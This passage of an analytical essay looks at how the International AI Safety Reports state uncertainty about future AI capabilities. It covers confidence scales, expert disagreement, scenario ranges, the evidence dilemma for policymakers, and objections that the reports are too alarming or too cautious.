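The IPCC also has a confidence scale, which doesn't require probabilities. Ratings run from very low to very high, depending on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. The growth of training compute since 2010 would probably get a high rating, because researchers have measured it across many models. Claims about how much AI will speed up AI research would get a low one.

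In his closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio wrote that he expected the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular pieces of research were. The later editions partly do this. For instance, the 2025 Report marks its estimate of algorithmic efficiency as having "higher uncertainty" than the figures beside it, and each section of the 2026 Report discusses evidence gaps. But neither report's chapter on future capabilities grades its findings on a common scale, so it's hard to compare the strength of their claims.

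### A calibrated version of one sentence

In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues write that within "the next few years", models "could reach research-level performance across specialised scientific domains". They attribute this to extrapolated trends and add that forecasts remain uncertain. A calibrated version would have to add five things:

- **The fields.** "Across specialised scientific domains" could mean all of them, most of them or a handful.
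- **The standard.** Just before this sentence, the writers report that leading models beat people with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Answering questions isn't the same as doing research, so "research-level" needs its own test.
- **The date.** "The next few years" could end in 2028 or 2031.
- **The probability.** "Could" is compatible with 5% and with 95%.
- **The confidence.** Readers need to know how good the evidence behind the probability is.

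The result might read, "It is about as likely as not (33–66%) that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will design and interpret experiments as well as a typical published researcher in both chemistry and biology, as judged by specialists who don't know who did the work (medium confidence)." The probability and confidence level are invented to show the form.

This version is longer and less comfortable to publish because it could later look foolish. It may also claim too much. The IPCC usually reserves its likelihood terms for findings in which it has high confidence, and the evidence on AI's research ability is probably too limited to justify high confidence. If so, the writers could still name the fields, the standard and the date, and state that their confidence is low.

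### How much do experts disagree?

Bengio and colleagues write that there is "little expert consensus" on which path AI progress will most likely take. They don't say how many experts favour each path, and neither did the earlier editions. When they describe current AI, they do say where most experts agree. The 2026 Report lists five things that "most experts agree" AI can do and five that it can't, such as carrying out projects that last several days, but it doesn't cite a survey for either list.

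"Little consensus" could mean that experts disagree with each other or that each expert is uncertain. Suppose five experts put 80% on a slowdown and 10% on an acceleration, while another five do the reverse. Their average is 45% for each outcome. The average would be the same if all ten gave 45% to each, but then they would agree about how uncertain the future is.

In the first case, half of the experts are badly wrong, and government officials could ask each side what evidence would change its mind. In the second case, there is no dispute to settle, and only better evidence would help. An average can't distinguish the two cases, so the report would need to show the spread of individual answers.

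The surveys in the 2026 Report don't fill this gap, because Bengio and colleagues give medians without the spread around them. Both groups in the survey on acceleration thought a threefold acceleration before 2029 was improbable, but they differed on how improbable. The nine specialists the OECD interviewed mostly expected something close to its two middle scenarios.

Such small samples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the phrase "little expert consensus" understates how much experts agree that the extremes are unlikely. Experts may disagree mostly about how much weight to give the extremes. That disagreement matters a great deal for planning, but it doesn't mean experts have no idea which path is most likely.

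According to the 2025 Report, there is "broad consensus" among researchers that it would be helpful to know more about how rapidly AI will advance and how to measure it.

### Does the range exclude anything?

One objection to the 2026 range is that it covers nearly every possible future, from a plateau to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance, with no upper limit. It excludes few outcomes other than AI systems getting worse.

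The range has also hardly changed with new evidence. Shortly after the Interim Report came out, Bengio wrote that trends in AI could plateau at any moment, or could accelerate if AI became a tool for speeding up AI research. The 2026 Report gives almost the same range after nearly two years of rapid progress, so it is unclear what evidence would narrow it at either end.

A wide range of plausible outcomes is still useful, because some people are sure that AI is about to stall and others are sure that machines will soon surpass people at everything. The International AI Safety Report indicates that the evidence doesn't justify either group's confidence. Its range would be more useful if "plausible" had a minimum probability.

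The reports describe an *evidence dilemma*, in which AI can advance faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks, so governments often have to act before they know enough. In the 2025 Report, Bengio explains that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce a risk if capabilities advance suddenly. Bengio and colleagues add in the 2026 Report that premature action could entrench ineffective measures or even do harm. They conclude that contingency planning across several scenarios is "essential".

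This is a good argument against relying entirely on one forecast. Governments often prepare for events that probably won't happen. Suppose preparing for a dramatic acceleration costs £1 billion and would avoid £20 billion of harm if the acceleration came. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of acceleration is above 5%. Both 8% and 20% are above that threshold, so the government can ignore the disagreement between superforecasters and experts.

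But the disagreement can matter if preparation would avoid only £10 billion of harm. The threshold then rises to 10%, and the two estimates lead to opposite decisions. A government that knows only that an acceleration is "plausible" can't tell whether its probability is above or below either threshold. So planning for several scenarios makes probabilities less necessary, but governments still need them.

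Bengio describes two approaches that may ease the dilemma. In one, companies or governments agree in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. In the other, developers must show that a model is safe before they release it. Neither requires predicting the year in which a dangerous ability will arrive.

The first approach still depends on pace, because measures take time to put in place. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in some way once it can complete tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours), and a government needs two years to respond. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 11-fold in two years, so the government has to act when AI can complete tasks of about 15 hours. If they double every four months, they grow 64-fold, and the government has to act when AI can complete tasks of less than three hours. A warning system designed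 for the slower rate would go off much too late if progress followed the faster one.

Bengio and colleagues recommend monitoring test results on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the emergence of new kinds of ability. They don't say which results would suggest a plateau or an acceleration. Adding those thresholds would answer much of the objection, even without probabilities, because readers could see which scenarios were becoming less likely as new results came in.

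### Too alarming or too cautious?

Ireland's nominee on the advisory panel, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, made the only objections recorded on the Interim Report's "Differing views" page. He found the tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the text describes the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest a bleak outlook for humanity whatever people did, and worried that this would weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked for more on how AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and on the role of human rights assessments.

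The text partly supports his complaint about tone. Bengio and his co-authors promise not to comment on policy options, but in their conclusion they invoke the precautionary principle and describe an "urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into addressing the risks. A long list of things that could go wrong, without probabilities, can also sound like a prediction.

In the writers' defence, their task was to assess risks, and the Interim Report mentions "very positive" outcomes alongside very negative ones. In the 2025 Report, Bengio seems to reply to Seoighe, although the report doesn't mention him. Bengio writes that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism", and that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned more directly that including a risk in the text doesn't necessarily mean it is likely or severe.

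On the pace of progress, there is a stronger case that the text has been too cautious. OpenAI's o3 surprised Bengio himself before the 2025 Report was published, and the 2026 Report's software projection used a doubling time of seven months, although recent models were improving much faster.

Some of this caution comes from the rules for choosing sources. In the Interim Report, Bengio commits to citing only high-quality work, and one criterion is that a piece "has been influential in the scientific community". This helps keep out weak claims and company marketing. But new results need time to become influential, so the rule favours older evidence, even though the newest results in this field are often the most surprising.

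The publication schedule adds to the delay. The 2026 Report draws on evidence published before December 2025. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 11-fold between that cut-off and the first anniversary of the Report's publication. An estimate that was accurate when the writers finished would look very cautious to a reader a year later.
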